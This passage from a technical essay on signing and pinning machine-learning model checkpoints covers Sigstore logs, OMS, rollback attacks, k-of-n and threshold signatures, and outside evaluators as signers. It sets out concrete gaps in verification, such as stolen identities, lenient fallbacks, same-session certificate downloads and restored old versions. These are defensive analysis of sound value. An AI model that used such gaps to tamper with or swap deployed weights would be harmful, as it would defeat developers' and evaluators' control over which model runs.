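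The names also differ in how specific they are. According to Sigstore, GitHub and GitLab identities include the branch, but an identity from the automation service Buildkite includes only the organization and the pipeline. On Google Cloud, the identity is a service account, so anyone who can run a program under that account holds the key.

Model hubs could add another layer of permissions. OpenSSF describes a trial with the hub Kaggle in which the hub's access controls determine who may sign for an organization. A publisher that uses such a service has to protect its list of hub members as carefully as it would a key.

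### Someone has to watch the log

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every machine-learning pipeline sign its models with Sigstore. The post says that companies can monitor signing events in Sigstore's log, Rekor, and so stop a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's own. This claim is too strong, because an insider with access to the signing account can make a valid signature, which Rekor will record like any other. The company may discover the signature afterwards if somebody is checking the log.

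Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) says that a log is useful because it lets people notice unexpected entries, and that most of this benefit is lost if nobody monitors it. The security company has been preparing rekor-monitor, which signers can run to search for new entries under their own identity, for production use. A service that would simply send alerts to subscribers was still only a proposal in December 2025.

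Monitoring has also been difficult in practice. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the company wanted to detect unexpected use of the automated identity that signs its AICR software releases. Rekor version 1 cannot be searched by such an identity, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 lets a program download entries in large batches, which made the scan about 100 times faster, enough for one process to keep up. NVIDIA moved its signing to version 2.

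But someone who steals the identity can choose which log to use. NVIDIA's verification software accepts entries from both versions of Rekor, so the thief could record a malicious release in version 1 while NVIDIA watches version 2. Watching Fulcio's certificate log would close this gap, since every keyless signature needs a certificate from Fulcio with either version. Sigstore recommends that all signers monitor that log.

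### Stolen accounts and revocation

Keyless signing largely solves the problem of stolen keys, because a key is useless once its certificate expires. But a thief who can log in as the publisher can still get new certificates at any time. Sigstore leaves account recovery to the identity provider and advises signers to protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware token. Sigstore can't enforce this because the login protocol provides no way to check whether an account uses a second factor.

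Recovering the account stops the thief from making new signatures but doesn't cancel old ones. If a thief takes over an account on Monday and the owner recovers it on Wednesday, a model the thief signed on Tuesday will still verify, because the certificate was valid at the time of signing. The Rekor entry can't be deleted either, according to the conference programme's announcement of a talk on recovering from stolen identities (KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, 2025).

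Verifiers need their own rule to reject Tuesday's model. They could block its digest, or refuse all signatures from that account dated between Monday and Wednesday. The second rule also covers malicious models not yet found and keeps the publisher's earlier signatures valid, which is impossible with a stolen bare key. But the verification command in the README for version 1.1.1 takes an account and a provider but no date range, so the verifier would have to add this check.

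A break-in at Sigstore itself would affect many more publishers. An intruder who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates in any name, and verifiers would accept them. These certificates would appear in the public log, and Sigstore could then revoke Fulcio's key through its root of trust. The root of trust is a set of five keys, any three of which can authorize a change. PyPI compares this dependence on Fulcio to web browsers' dependence on certificate authorities. A publisher that uses a bare key avoids this dependence but must protect and distribute the key.

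### Private Sigstore instances

A company can also run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor. Signers and verifiers then use a configuration file with the addresses and public keys of the private services.

Confidentiality is one reason to do this. An entry in the public log includes a digest, a signature and a certificate, so a developer that signed unreleased checkpoints there would reveal when it signed them and under which accounts. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners, some of whom worried about exposing company information this way. One supported the log but wanted to be "careful who it's transparent to". Others had reached limits on how many signatures the public service would accept. Only two had deployed private instances, and several blamed poor documentation and difficult setup.

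A private log provides weaker evidence than a public one, because the company that makes the signatures also runs the services that record them. An administrator who controlled the private Fulcio could issue a certificate in any employee's name. Someone who controlled the log and the timestamps could backdate a signature, or remove an entry and rebuild the tree. Outside monitors would normally expose such a change by comparing roots, but a private log may have no outside monitors. The log can still help the company investigate an employee who has no access to these services, but it offers outsiders little protection against the company itself or an insider who administers the whole system.

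The company could regain some of this protection by regularly sending the signed root of its log to an outside organization. The root is a single digest and reveals nothing about the models. If the company later rewrote an old entry, the outside organization could show that the log no longer matched the root it had received. It could not tell whether an entry was truthful when the company first made it.

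## The cases for a publisher's signature and for a pinned hash

Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model against its publisher's signature, which lets recipients confirm that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. CoSAI and Google agree. The main alternative is to check the model against a pinned hash. The argument for this is that if the people who reviewed a model recorded its digest, a file that matches the digest needs no signature.

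### The claimant model

CoSAI bases its recommendation on what it calls the claimant model. A named party, the claimant, signs a statement about a model. A consumer who trusts the claimant and finds the signature valid then believes the statement. If the statement turns out to be false, the consumer trusts the claimant less. CoSAI favours this approach because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data or the pipeline that produced it, so they often have to rely on someone's word.

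CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | General form | Example | How a false claim might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A states that model X has digest d | A publisher signs the manifest of a new release | The publisher's training records list a different digest |
| Provenance | A states that process P made model X from inputs I | A developer states which base model it fine-tuned, and on what data | The weights turn out to resemble a different base model |
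| Property | A states that model X has a certain property | A laboratory states the model's score on a test | Someone with the weights repeats the test and gets a different score |

An OMS signature currently makes only an integrity claim, because the signed statement contains little beyond file names and digests.

The threat of losing trust deters false claims only if someone can detect them. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that a model card may describe a model as trained from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. Signing the card would not make it true. Cisco's toolkit compares two models' architectures and, if that is inconclusive, their tokenizers and weights, looking for patterns that survive fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore test some provenance claims about models whose weights are distributed.

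They can't run such a test on closed weights. The "consumer" that checks the claim is then a program on the developer's own servers, so the developer would have to withdraw trust from itself. Customers can switch to another provider, but only if they learn that the claim was false. Even if the developer does lose trust, the consumer has already used the model by then. CoSAI presents the approach mainly as a way to make it easier to respond to compromises.

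CoSAI also argues that attackers who want to hide must compromise several parties, such as the infrastructure that builds the model and the certificate authority that issues signing certificates. An automated job that both builds and signs a model removes this protection, because an intruder who controls the job can obtain a genuine certificate without compromising the certificate authority.

CoSAI's further claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is plainly too strong. A signature ties a model to its producer, so if the model causes harm, the producer will find it harder to deny having released it.

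### What signing prevents a distributor from doing

Distributors, such as Hugging Face and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, store models and pass them on. A customer who downloads an unsigned model has to trust the distributor to deliver the files that the producer uploaded. If the producer has signed the model, any change to a file by a distributor that lacks the producer's key will make the customer's signature check fail. CoSAI concludes that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters a model.

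This holds only if customers check signatures and refuse unsigned models, since a distributor could otherwise delete the signature. They also need to get the producer's key or identity from a source other than the distributor. Even then, the distributor can't alter a signed model but can deliver a different one that the same producer signed.

CoSAI suggests that model hubs check signatures on upload and reject models with invalid signatures or with files that the manifest doesn't list. This protects the hub's systems and customers who don't verify models themselves, but it adds little for customers who do.

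### Adoption since 2025

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA says this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. It signs each version just before publication. The model's page then shows a "Signed" badge, and a command-line listing shows which models have a signed version.

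Google's work with the model hub Kaggle is less advanced than some descriptions suggest. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but it also calls the work an experiment and lists the features of a "prototyped implementation". HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, likewise describes Google as "prototyping" it there.

In the Kaggle prototype, authors upload models as usual and the hub signs for them, using each author's identity on the hub. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the result. Authors have almost nothing to learn, but CoSAI's argument about distributors no longer applies, because this distributor can sign. The hub is also an identity provider, so an intruder there could obtain certificates in any author's name. The false signatures would appear in Sigstore's public log, where authors who monitor the log could find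 them. Users can verify models themselves, though one of OpenSSF's two methods is a notebook (a web page that runs code) hosted on the hub.

Others have adopted signing more narrowly. IBM signs its Granite models. Hugging Face, which has more than 2 million models according to Help Net Security, has introduced signatures for compute kernels rather than models. These kernels are small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor. Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature* documents the command for checking the signatures. In its sample output, one kernel passes, and the tool can't verify another because it finds no signature.

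NVIDIA has extended OMS to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells publishers to scan a skill, deal with the findings and complete a descriptive card before signing the exact folder they will publish. It also says the signature "does not prove a skill is safe", only that the released skill is the one somebody signed.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* also introduced an add-on that lets recipients check model signatures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. But in April 2026, Help Net Security reported that many repositories provided only limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it had been modified.

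### The "Signed" badge on a Llama model

NVIDIA illustrates its badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The badge appears below the model's description, version number, date and size (131.43 GB). A reader could easily conclude that Meta had signed the model.

But the signature is NVIDIA's, and customers check it with NVIDIA's certificate. The newer instructions, *Model Signature Verification*, use a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as their example and accurately state that a successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files and that nobody has tampered with them. If someone had altered the model before it reached NVIDIA, or while NVIDIA was optimizing and packaging it, NVIDIA would have signed the altered files and the customer's check would still succeed.

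CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing, and the Llama example shows how they differ.

- **Basic artifact integrity.** A signature ties the files to whoever signed them. NVIDIA's signature on the Llama files does this.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Meta would sign its original files, and NVIDIA would sign a statement that it made its version from files with Meta's digest. Customers could then trace the model back to Meta.
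- **Structured attestations and policy.** Signed statements would also describe how the companies trained and tested the model, and software would enforce rules about them. For instance, it might refuse any model trained on a dataset that the customer has banned.

CoSAI expects companies at different levels to exchange models, so a customer with strict rules will need a fallback for suppliers who provide only a basic signature. If the fallback is lenient, an attacker could delete an attestation that mentions a banned dataset, and the model would then look like it came from a supplier who never provides attestations.

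Another weakness of NVIDIA's instructions is that customers download the model, signature and certificate from NGC in the same session. An intruder who controlled NGC could alter the model, sign it with a new key, and supply a certificate for that key. A customer following the instructions for the first time would then see a message that verification had succeeded. Only customers who had already saved the genuine certificate, or who got it through another channel, would notice the change.

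NVIDIA does advise customers to check the verification software independently, by comparing the downloaded model-signing package with an expected SHA-256 digest. Publishing the certificate's digest outside NGC would protect the certificate in the same way.

### Why a recorded digest may be enough

In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) describes hearing the same objection to signatures four or five times in a month. Software developers already download packages over an encrypted connection, and their lockfiles record the exact digest of every package they use, so they ask what a signature would add. Nesbitt supports signing but concedes that its visible benefit on an ordinary day is close to nothing.

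Some developers release models with little more than a hash. The French company Mistral has announced models by posting a magnet link, a line of text that contains a digest and lets file-sharing software find the matching files. As long as users have the genuine link, they don't need to trust the strangers whose computers they download from, because their software rejects any piece that doesn't match.

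The case for pinning is strongest when someone has reviewed the model. If the evaluators tested files with digest d and a server is about to load files with the same digest, they are the same files unless someone has broken the hash function. This holds regardless of who signed them, whether the certificate has expired, or whether someone has since stolen the publisher's key. A thief could use the key to sign a malicious model but couldn't make that model's digest equal d.

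Pins can also expose a publisher that gives different customers different models, because the customers can compare digests. A publisher could sign two versions and record both in Sigstore's public log, and each customer's signature check would succeed, although Google says the log ensures that "any user would get the exact same model".

### Pinning a folder of files

A checkpoint has several files, so signing or pinning it with one digest requires a rule for combining them. Joining their contents end to end and hashing the result is unsafe, because someone could move bytes from one file to another without changing the digest. For example, two files containing "ab" and "c" join to give "abc", and so do two files containing "a" and "bc".

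*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore defines the pin over a manifest. The reviewer hashes the manifest's text to get the pin P. Before loading the model, the verifier builds a manifest from the files on disk, hashes it and compares the result with P. Altering, removing or adding a file changes the manifest and therefore its digest. The manifest's text also includes the file names, so renaming `config.json` to `config.bak` changes its digest too, although the same change left the toy model's root digest R unchanged.

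Both sides must write the manifest identically, including file order and spacing. Kliukovkin suggests that the digest of the OMS statement could serve as the pin, so nobody would need to invent a format. The pin would then also not cover any files that the signer excluded from the manifest.

### Old versions and wrong models

A verifier can check a pinned hash to find out whether the files are the ones somebody chose, or check a signature to find out whether a particular party signed them. The two checks can give different results once that party has signed more than one model, as nearly every publisher has.

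In the earlier example of a restored release, the publisher signed a faulty version 2 and then a corrected version 3. Suppose a company has reviewed version 3 and recorded its digest, and the publisher has also signed a research model without safety training. An attacker can write to the company's storage but has no signing key. The table compares a server that checks only for the publisher's signature with one that checks only the pinned digest.

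| Files on the server | Signature check | Pin check |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3, unchanged | Accepted | Accepted |
| Version 3 with an altered tokenizer | Rejected | Rejected |
| Version 2 with its original signature | Accepted | Rejected |
| The research model with its original signature | Accepted | Rejected |
| Version 4, new and not yet reviewed | Accepted | Rejected |
| An impostor's model, after someone replaced the recorded digest | Rejected | Accepted |

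Restoring version 2 is a rollback attack. In a related attack, called a freeze, the attacker withholds updates to keep a server on an old version. Kliukovkin explains both weaknesses by saying that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent", so any model the accepted identity has ever signed will pass verification.

NVIDIA's instructions have this gap. The verification command takes a folder, a signature file and a certificate, but no model name or version, so it will accept any model NVIDIA has signed as long as the matching signature file comes with it. The version label in the Llama example is `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, which suggests NVIDIA had corrected an earlier build. If NVIDIA signed that build too, an attacker could restore it and the customer's check would still succeed.

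A verifier can narrow the gap without a pin by also requiring the expected model name and, where the statement includes one, the version, as Kliukovkin proposes. Checking the name would stop the research model. Stopping version 2 is harder. OMS statements have no version field yet, so the publisher would have to put the version into the name.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, limits both rollback and freeze attacks. The publisher regularly signs a short list of current releases, and each list has a serial number and an expiry date. The verifier stores the highest serial number it has received and rejects any list that has a lower number or has expired. Kliukovkin treats freshness as an open question for models.

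Even a perfect freshness check shows only that a model is the publisher's latest, so it would accept version 4 before anyone had tested it. That may be better for an ordinary customer who is waiting for a security fix and would find a pin that blocks version 4 a nuisance. But a developer who bases a release decision on tests of version 3 needs the pin to block version 4, because those tests are not evidence about the new version.

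### Getting the right digest to the verifier

The pin's weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it depends on the verifier having the right digest. The verifier can end up with the wrong one because of an error when somebody first records it or at any time afterwards.

Nesbitt's main argument is that a hash in a lockfile can show that the bytes haven't changed since a developer locked them, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". If an engineer downloads an impostor's model and records its digest, every later check will accept that model.

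A proper review partly answers this objection. When evaluators record the digest of the files they tested, those files are the reviewed checkpoint by definition. But an impostor's model might contain a backdoor that the tests miss, so evaluators still have a reason to check the publisher's signature before testing.

Signatures can't guarantee the right bytes either. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds learned that intruders had inserted malicious code into its product during the build. The company's normal process then signed the infected update, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. The intruders didn't need the signing key, though CoSAI cites the incident as an example of what can follow when signing keys leak. Pinning the infected update's hash wouldn't have helped customers, but pinning an earlier, clean version would have kept the update out. Nesbitt's case for signing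 includes in-toto records of each build step, which can reveal some changes that a publisher's signature can't.

The other danger is that someone changes the digest after the reviewers have recorded it. Kliukovkin assumes that the deployment settings, which hold the pinned digest, are trustworthy, and observes that an attacker who can rewrite them defeats any check on the model files. That includes a signature check, because the settings also specify the accepted signer.

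Pinned hashes have to be changed more often than a signer's name or key, which can stay the same for years. A company that pins hashes for 30 models and updates each model monthly has to distribute 360 new digests a year. Signing the digests lets the company send them over channels it doesn't fully trust.

### Signing the pins

Many projects already combine the two methods. Ubuntu publishes a file listing the digest of each download and a second file with a signature over that list. Hugging Face's kernels tool works similarly. It checks that an approved identity signed a small metadata file and that nobody has altered that file, then compares the kernel's other files with a digest inside it. An OMS signature also covers a list of digests.

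In all of these cases the publisher signs, so the signature shows which files the publisher released. It doesn't show which of them a customer's evaluators have reviewed. The evaluators can provide that information with a signed statement of their own:

1. They verify the publisher's signature on a new model, using a key or certificate they obtained separately.
2. They compute the digest of the whole folder and test those same files.
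3. If the model passes, they sign a short statement that the model with digest d may run on a particular service.
4. Before loading the model, the server checks the evaluators' signature on the statement and compares the files with d.

In CoSAI's terms, the statement is a property claim that the evaluators approved the model. The server now needs only the evaluators' key. If a thief steals the publisher's key, models that have already passed review are unaffected, and a new malicious model would still need the evaluators' approval.

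Rollback remains possible because the evaluators may once have approved version 2. An attacker could restore its files together with the old approval, and both checks would succeed. The evaluators can prevent this by signing one list of everything currently approved, as TUF does. If list 12 includes version 2 and list 13 drops it, a server that has received list 13 will refuse list 12. A newly installed server hasn't received list 13, so it must rely on list 12's expiry date. If lists expire after seven days, an attacker can exploit an old one for at most a week. The evaluators then have to sign a new list every week even when nothing has changed, and if they miss one, the servers will refuse to load any model.

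## The case for requiring several signers

A signed list of approved models is only as trustworthy as whoever can sign it. If one evaluator holds the key, that person can add any model, and so can anyone who steals the key or threatens its holder. *The giant security hole in auto-updating software*, an undated blog essay, gives the example of an employee whose child is kidnapped. The essay's remedy is to have six key holders and require any three of them to sign each update.

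Under k-of-n signing, a release is valid only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, built this rule into TUF, their framework for software updates. One of their examples is a 2008 break-in at Red Hat, where an intruder signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key had stayed safe in special hardware, but customers' computers would still have accepted the signatures. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key.

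### Separate signatures that the verifier counts

In the simplest arrangement, each of the n people has their own key pair and signs the same statement. The verifier has a list of the n public keys and the number k. In TUF, this list is part of a file that also sets out which role each key belongs to. In simplified form, the entry for the role that decides which files users may install could be:

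```
"targets": {"keys": [Ana, Ben, Chen, Dana, Eli], "threshold": 3}
```

An attacker with two of these keys can't make a release valid. But the verifier has to count people rather than signatures, or Ana could sign three times. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified verification procedure that discards records with invalid signatures and counts the rest. The procedure doesn't show a check that the remaining records come from different people, so a programmer who copied it literally might need to add one.

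The list also needs protection, because anyone who can replace it can set the threshold to 1. In TUF, the members of a root role sign the list, and that role has its own threshold. With in-toto, a project owner signs the rules, and Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that no attacker has the owner's key. If a company gave this key to one person, that person could change the rules to require one signer instead of five.

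Samuel and colleagues chose separate signatures because they are simple and avoid attacks on the more complicated key setup of other schemes. The verifier also learns who signed. They mention that the signatures take up more space as their number grows, but this hardly matters beside a 16-gigabyte checkpoint.

### One key divided into shares

In a threshold signature scheme, several people hold shares of one private key, and a minimum number of them must work together to sign. They produce one ordinary signature, so the verifier doesn't have to count how many people signed.

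The earlier RSA example shows how this can work. The private key was (33, 7), and the signature on the digest 5 was 14. Suppose that Ana now holds the number 3 and Ben holds 4, which add up to 7. Ana raises 5 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 26. Ben raises 5 to the 4th power and gets 31. Multiplying their results gives the signature:

26 × 31 = 806, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33.

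The verifier checks it with the same public key as before and can't tell that two people made it.

Here both people must take part. To let any two of three people sign, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 2x, and the three holders would receive the points (1, 9), (2, 11) and (3, 13). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through only one of them could cross the axis at any height. A three-of-five rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers, and they combine partial signatures so that nobody has to reconstruct the key. If the holders instead reconstruct it on one computer each time they sign, whoever controls that computer can copy it.

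With a threshold signature, existing verification software works unchanged, and many schemes let a company replace a holder without changing the public key. But outsiders can't tell who signed, or whether the key was ever divided. An administrator who generated the key before splitting it might have kept a copy. Some schemes prevent this by having the holders generate their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists, but outsiders can't verify that the company used such a scheme.

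### An evaluator and a release officer

Under a three-of-five rule, all three signers could be release engineers who never read the evaluation results. Role separation requires signatures from people with different jobs. The evaluator signs the digest of the files they tested, the release officer signs the digest of the files to be shipped, and the verifier requires the two digests to match.

In-toto has a suitable format for this. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps of a process, who may perform each step, and how many of them must do so. Each person then signs a record of the files they worked on, with a digest for each file. A layout for releasing a checkpoint could look like this in simplified form:

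```
step "evaluate"   signers: Ana, Ben, Chen   threshold: 2
step "release"    signers: Dana, Eli        threshold: 1
                  files: MATCH * WITH MATERIALS FROM evaluate
```

"Materials" are the files that go into a step, so the last line requires the released files to have the digests that the evaluators recorded. In the toy model, the evaluators' records list 3e23e816 for the weights. If Dana signs a release record with any other digest for that file, verification fails even though every signature is valid.

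Dividing the work between two roles doesn't help if the same person holds both roles' keys. Samuel and colleagues also distinguish shared responsibility, where both roles must sign, from delegation, where one role authorizes another to act for it. If the evaluators delegate their signature to the release officer, the officer can supply both signatures and the protection is lost.

If engineers quantize the model after evaluation, either the evaluators have to test the quantized files or the layout needs another step in which a named party vouches for the conversion.

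### Two-party review of code and of weights

Software companies already have a similar rule for source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades how well a producer protects its software from tampering. In version 1.2, the highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch. In one of SLSA's examples, a contractor with access to SushiSwap's code added a change that sent cryptocurrency to themself, and a second reviewer might have caught it.

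The detailed requirements, in SLSA's *Source*, contain several rules that would also be useful for checkpoints:

- Approval applies to the final version. If someone changes the code during review, the reviewers must look at the change too. For a checkpoint, this means that signers approve a digest and not a version label.
- Approval applies in one context. Moving reviewed code to another branch normally requires a new review. Approval of a checkpoint for internal testing should likewise not count as approval for public release.
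- An organization may exempt an automated program from two-party review, but only if no one person can influence the program's identity or code. A signing job whose instructions one engineer can edit would not qualify.

Another rule, that reviewers must get a clear view of what will change, is harder to transfer. For source code, this view is a list of added and deleted lines. Reviewers can't compare weights this way, so in two-party review of a checkpoint they have to examine the evidence about it, such as the training records and test results, and check that this evidence refers to the right digest.

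### What OMS supports

OMS puts each signature in an envelope that could hold several, but the Sigstore bundle around the envelope allows only one. According to Sigstore's *package v1*, the reference page for the bundle's fields, the envelope must have exactly one signature, and software must reject it otherwise, even if every signature is valid. Sigstore's reasons are that a single signature simplifies the verification logic and that a bundle has room for only one set of verification material.

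A k-of-n rule with separate signatures needs at least k bundles, and a program that counts them:

```
count = 0
for each person on the list of accepted signers:
    if a bundle from this person verifies against the files
       and its manifest lists every file in the model:
        count = count + 1
load the model only if count is at least k
```

The loop goes through people, so a second bundle from Ana doesn't count as another approval. The manifest check is necessary because signers can exclude files. Without it, the model could pass even if Ben's signature left out the conversation template and only Ana had approved that file. The bundles are best kept outside the model's folder because the tool could mistake a second signature file inside it for an unauthorized addition.

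Bean, who posts as ralphbean, has since written code for the proposed single file of bundles, now named `claims.jsonl`. The file could hold the signatures for a k-of-n release, one that needs signatures from at least k of n signers, but the verifier's trust policy would still have to require them. Deleting a line from the file could only lower the number of signatures the verifier counts.

Threshold signatures need just one bundle, provided that the scheme produces a type of signature the tool accepts. As hsiangjenli shows in the tutorial on the tool's code, signing with a key file uses ECDSA, a common algorithm based on elliptic curves. This is inconvenient, because ECDSA is harder to divide among several people than its main rival, Ed25519. Let d be the private key and u a secret number that the signer uses once. Leaving out the details, the secret part of each calculation is:

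Ed25519: s = u + c·d

ECDSA: s = (h + x·d) / u

The other letters stand for values that don't need to be secret. With Ed25519, if d = d₁ + d₂ and u = u₁ + u₂, one person can compute u₁ + c·d₁, the other can compute u₂ + c·d₂, and the sum is the signature. With ECDSA, they would have to divide by u₁ + u₂ without either knowing the total, which takes a more complicated exchange of messages. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this, and companies that store cryptocurrency use them. These protocols produce an ordinary ECDSA signature, so the OMS tool could verify it if the group's key is on a curve the tool supports.

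FROST, a well-known threshold scheme, can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures, but the OMS tool's ECDSA code can't check them. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a new setting that lets the operators of Sigstore's Fulcio and Rekor services choose which algorithms to accept, including Ed25519 alone. The OMS tool would still need its own change before a company could use FROST with it.

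Keyless signing has no long-term key to split among several people. Instead, a company can have several people sign from their own accounts and count the resulting signature bundles, or it can require a second person's approval before an automated job signs. With the second option, the verifier has to trust the job's settings.

### How much protection several signers give

Suppose each of five key holders is corrupt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are corrupt is

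10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. This is 43 times lower than the 5% risk from a single key holder.

A higher threshold is safer, but it makes delays to legitimate releases more likely. The table also assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable on any given day.

| Signatures required, out of five | Enough corrupt holders to sign | Too few holders available |
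|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A shared signing account that any of five people can use alone (first row) is more than four times as risky as a key held by one person, because any of the five can misuse it.

The layout with three evaluators and two release officers also requires three signatures from five people. An attacker would need two corrupt evaluators (0.73%) and one corrupt release officer (9.75%), and the probability of both is about 0.07%. This is lower than for the three-of-five rule because fewer combinations of people can provide the required signatures.

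These figures assume that the key holders are independent, which colleagues seldom are. Suppose three of the five report to the same manager, who could pressure them all into signing and has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If all five also sign on laptops controlled by one administrator, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over that administrator's account, the risk rises to about 3.1%. If the manager were as likely to be corrupt as anyone else, at 5%, the three-of-five rule would be slightly riskier than relying on one independent key holder, even without the laptop risk.

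Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key, and recommend keeping them on separate systems with different passwords. They also write that nobody can clearly quantify the risk that a key will be compromised. The percentages here are therefore useful only for comparing arrangements, and they suggest that a company would gain more by choosing signers with different managers, machines and login administrators than by adding a sixth person from the same team.

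Collusion is a harder problem. The in-toto specification is based on the assumption that no two developers will jointly introduce a vulnerability, whether deliberately or because someone has deceived them. If all the signers copy the digest from the same web page, an attacker who edits that page could easily get three honest people to sign the wrong checkpoint. Each signer should compute the digest from the files or get it directly from the evaluators.

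### Two-party controls at frontier developers

Frontier developers have mostly described two-party controls as limits on access. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, and said the measures were meant to make weights harder to steal. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that its internal access system could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including weights. SLSA's case study in protecting a company's own software is about code: it cites Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, which controls which programs may run in Google's data centres.

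Controls that stop a thief from reading the weights don't necessarily stop a saboteur from changing them or getting a server to load different ones.

| Control | Helps prevent theft | Helps prevent alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to read the weights | Yes | No |
| Two people approve access to change the weights | No | Yes, in the storage it covers |
| Servers load only checkpoints with k signatures | No | Yes, on servers that enforce the check |

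Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements fit the first row. They would also fit the second if "access" includes permission to write, but the statements don't make that clear. What the second person approves also matters. If two colleagues grant an engineer access for a week, the engineer can act alone until it expires, whereas a signature on a checkpoint's digest authorizes only that checkpoint.

Signing can't replace access controls, because a thief can run stolen weights on a server that doesn't check signatures.

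### Outside evaluators as signers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei's essay also called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. None of these steps includes a signing role for the evaluators. Without one, they could examine a model and report their concerns, but they would have no cryptographic control over which files the company deploys.

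The formats an evaluator would need to sign claims about a model largely exist. CoSAI notes that parties other than the producer can add claims about a model's capabilities as separate attestations. The in-toto project maintains predicates for common kinds of claims and accepts proposals for new ones. An evaluator could sign a narrow statement, such as "we ran these tests on the model with root digest R on this date", without declaring the model safe.

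An outside signer would be valuable mainly for its independence. In the example with the shared manager and laptops, the total risk was 3.1%. Also requiring a signature from an outsider with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt would reduce that risk to about 0.15%. To stay independent, the evaluators would have to compute the digest themselves and keep their key on equipment that the developer doesn't manage. A login account issued by the developer wouldn't be enough, because the developer's administrators might be able to sign with it.

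Making the signature a condition of release would give the outside evaluators a veto, which a developer may well resist. With closed weights, the developer could also remove the evaluators' key from its servers' trust policy. But even an optional signature would give the evaluators a dated record of which checkpoint they tested. If an investigator later obtained the digest of the deployed files, the developer could not plausibly claim that the evaluators had tested a different checkpoint.

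### Delay, lost keys and careless signers

Waiting for several signatures could hold up an urgent security fix. The delay affects only new checkpoints, though, because restarting or adding servers requires no new approval. A company can also let one person take a model offline while requiring three to deploy a replacement. TUF, too, requires more signatures where the danger is greater. Samuel and colleagues recommend several signatures for the list of keys and the list of files, and a single automated key for the frequent messages that show whether the list is up to date.

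Lost keys are a serious problem for small groups. Samuel and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from both of two keys as a minimum, which protects against one theft but lets one lost key stop all releases. Adding a third key and requiring any two lets releases continue after one is lost. In TUF, the root role can replace lost or stolen keys by signing a new list. If an attacker gets enough root keys to sign one, users need another trusted channel to receive replacements, so these keys should stay offline and be used rarely.

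The hardest objection to answer is that people may sign without looking. Suppose that two of the five holders approve whatever their colleagues send them. One corrupt person among the other three can then release any checkpoint. The probability that at least one of those three is corrupt is 14%, nearly three times the risk from a single careful key holder. Adding more signers may make this worse, since each can assume that somebody else has checked.

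Giving signers different tasks is a better remedy than adding more signers. For example, an evaluator can be required to produce the digest from the test run, and a release officer to compare it with the files about to ship. Software can block the evaluator's signature until the tests have finished. Companies can also occasionally submit a checkpoint with the wrong digest and record who approves it, which can reveal signers who don't notice the error. None of these measures can make someone read the test results carefully.

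## The case for attestations made by the training pipeline or by hardware

Even careful signers at release see only the finished files and reports about them, so they can't know first-hand whether the training job wrote those files. The system that runs the job can record which files the job writes as it runs, so some researchers and industry groups want the evidence about a checkpoint to come from that system.

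Early signing, which CoSAI recommends in addition to signing at publication, can reveal changes made between the two signatures. Suppose the last training job signs digest 9b07 on Monday and the publishing system signs d8a1 on Friday. The mismatch shows that the model changed during the week, which Friday's signature alone would not reveal. The training job should compute its digest from the data it is writing, because someone could alter the files in shared storage before the job reads them back.

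SLSA applies the same idea to ordinary software. Its Build Level 1 requires only a record of how a program was built, and that record is easy to forge. Level 2 requires the build platform to sign the record, and Level 3 also requires the platform to keep the signing key away from the steps that its users control. For a model, those steps would include the training script, so a researcher who edited the script couldn't use it to sign a false record.

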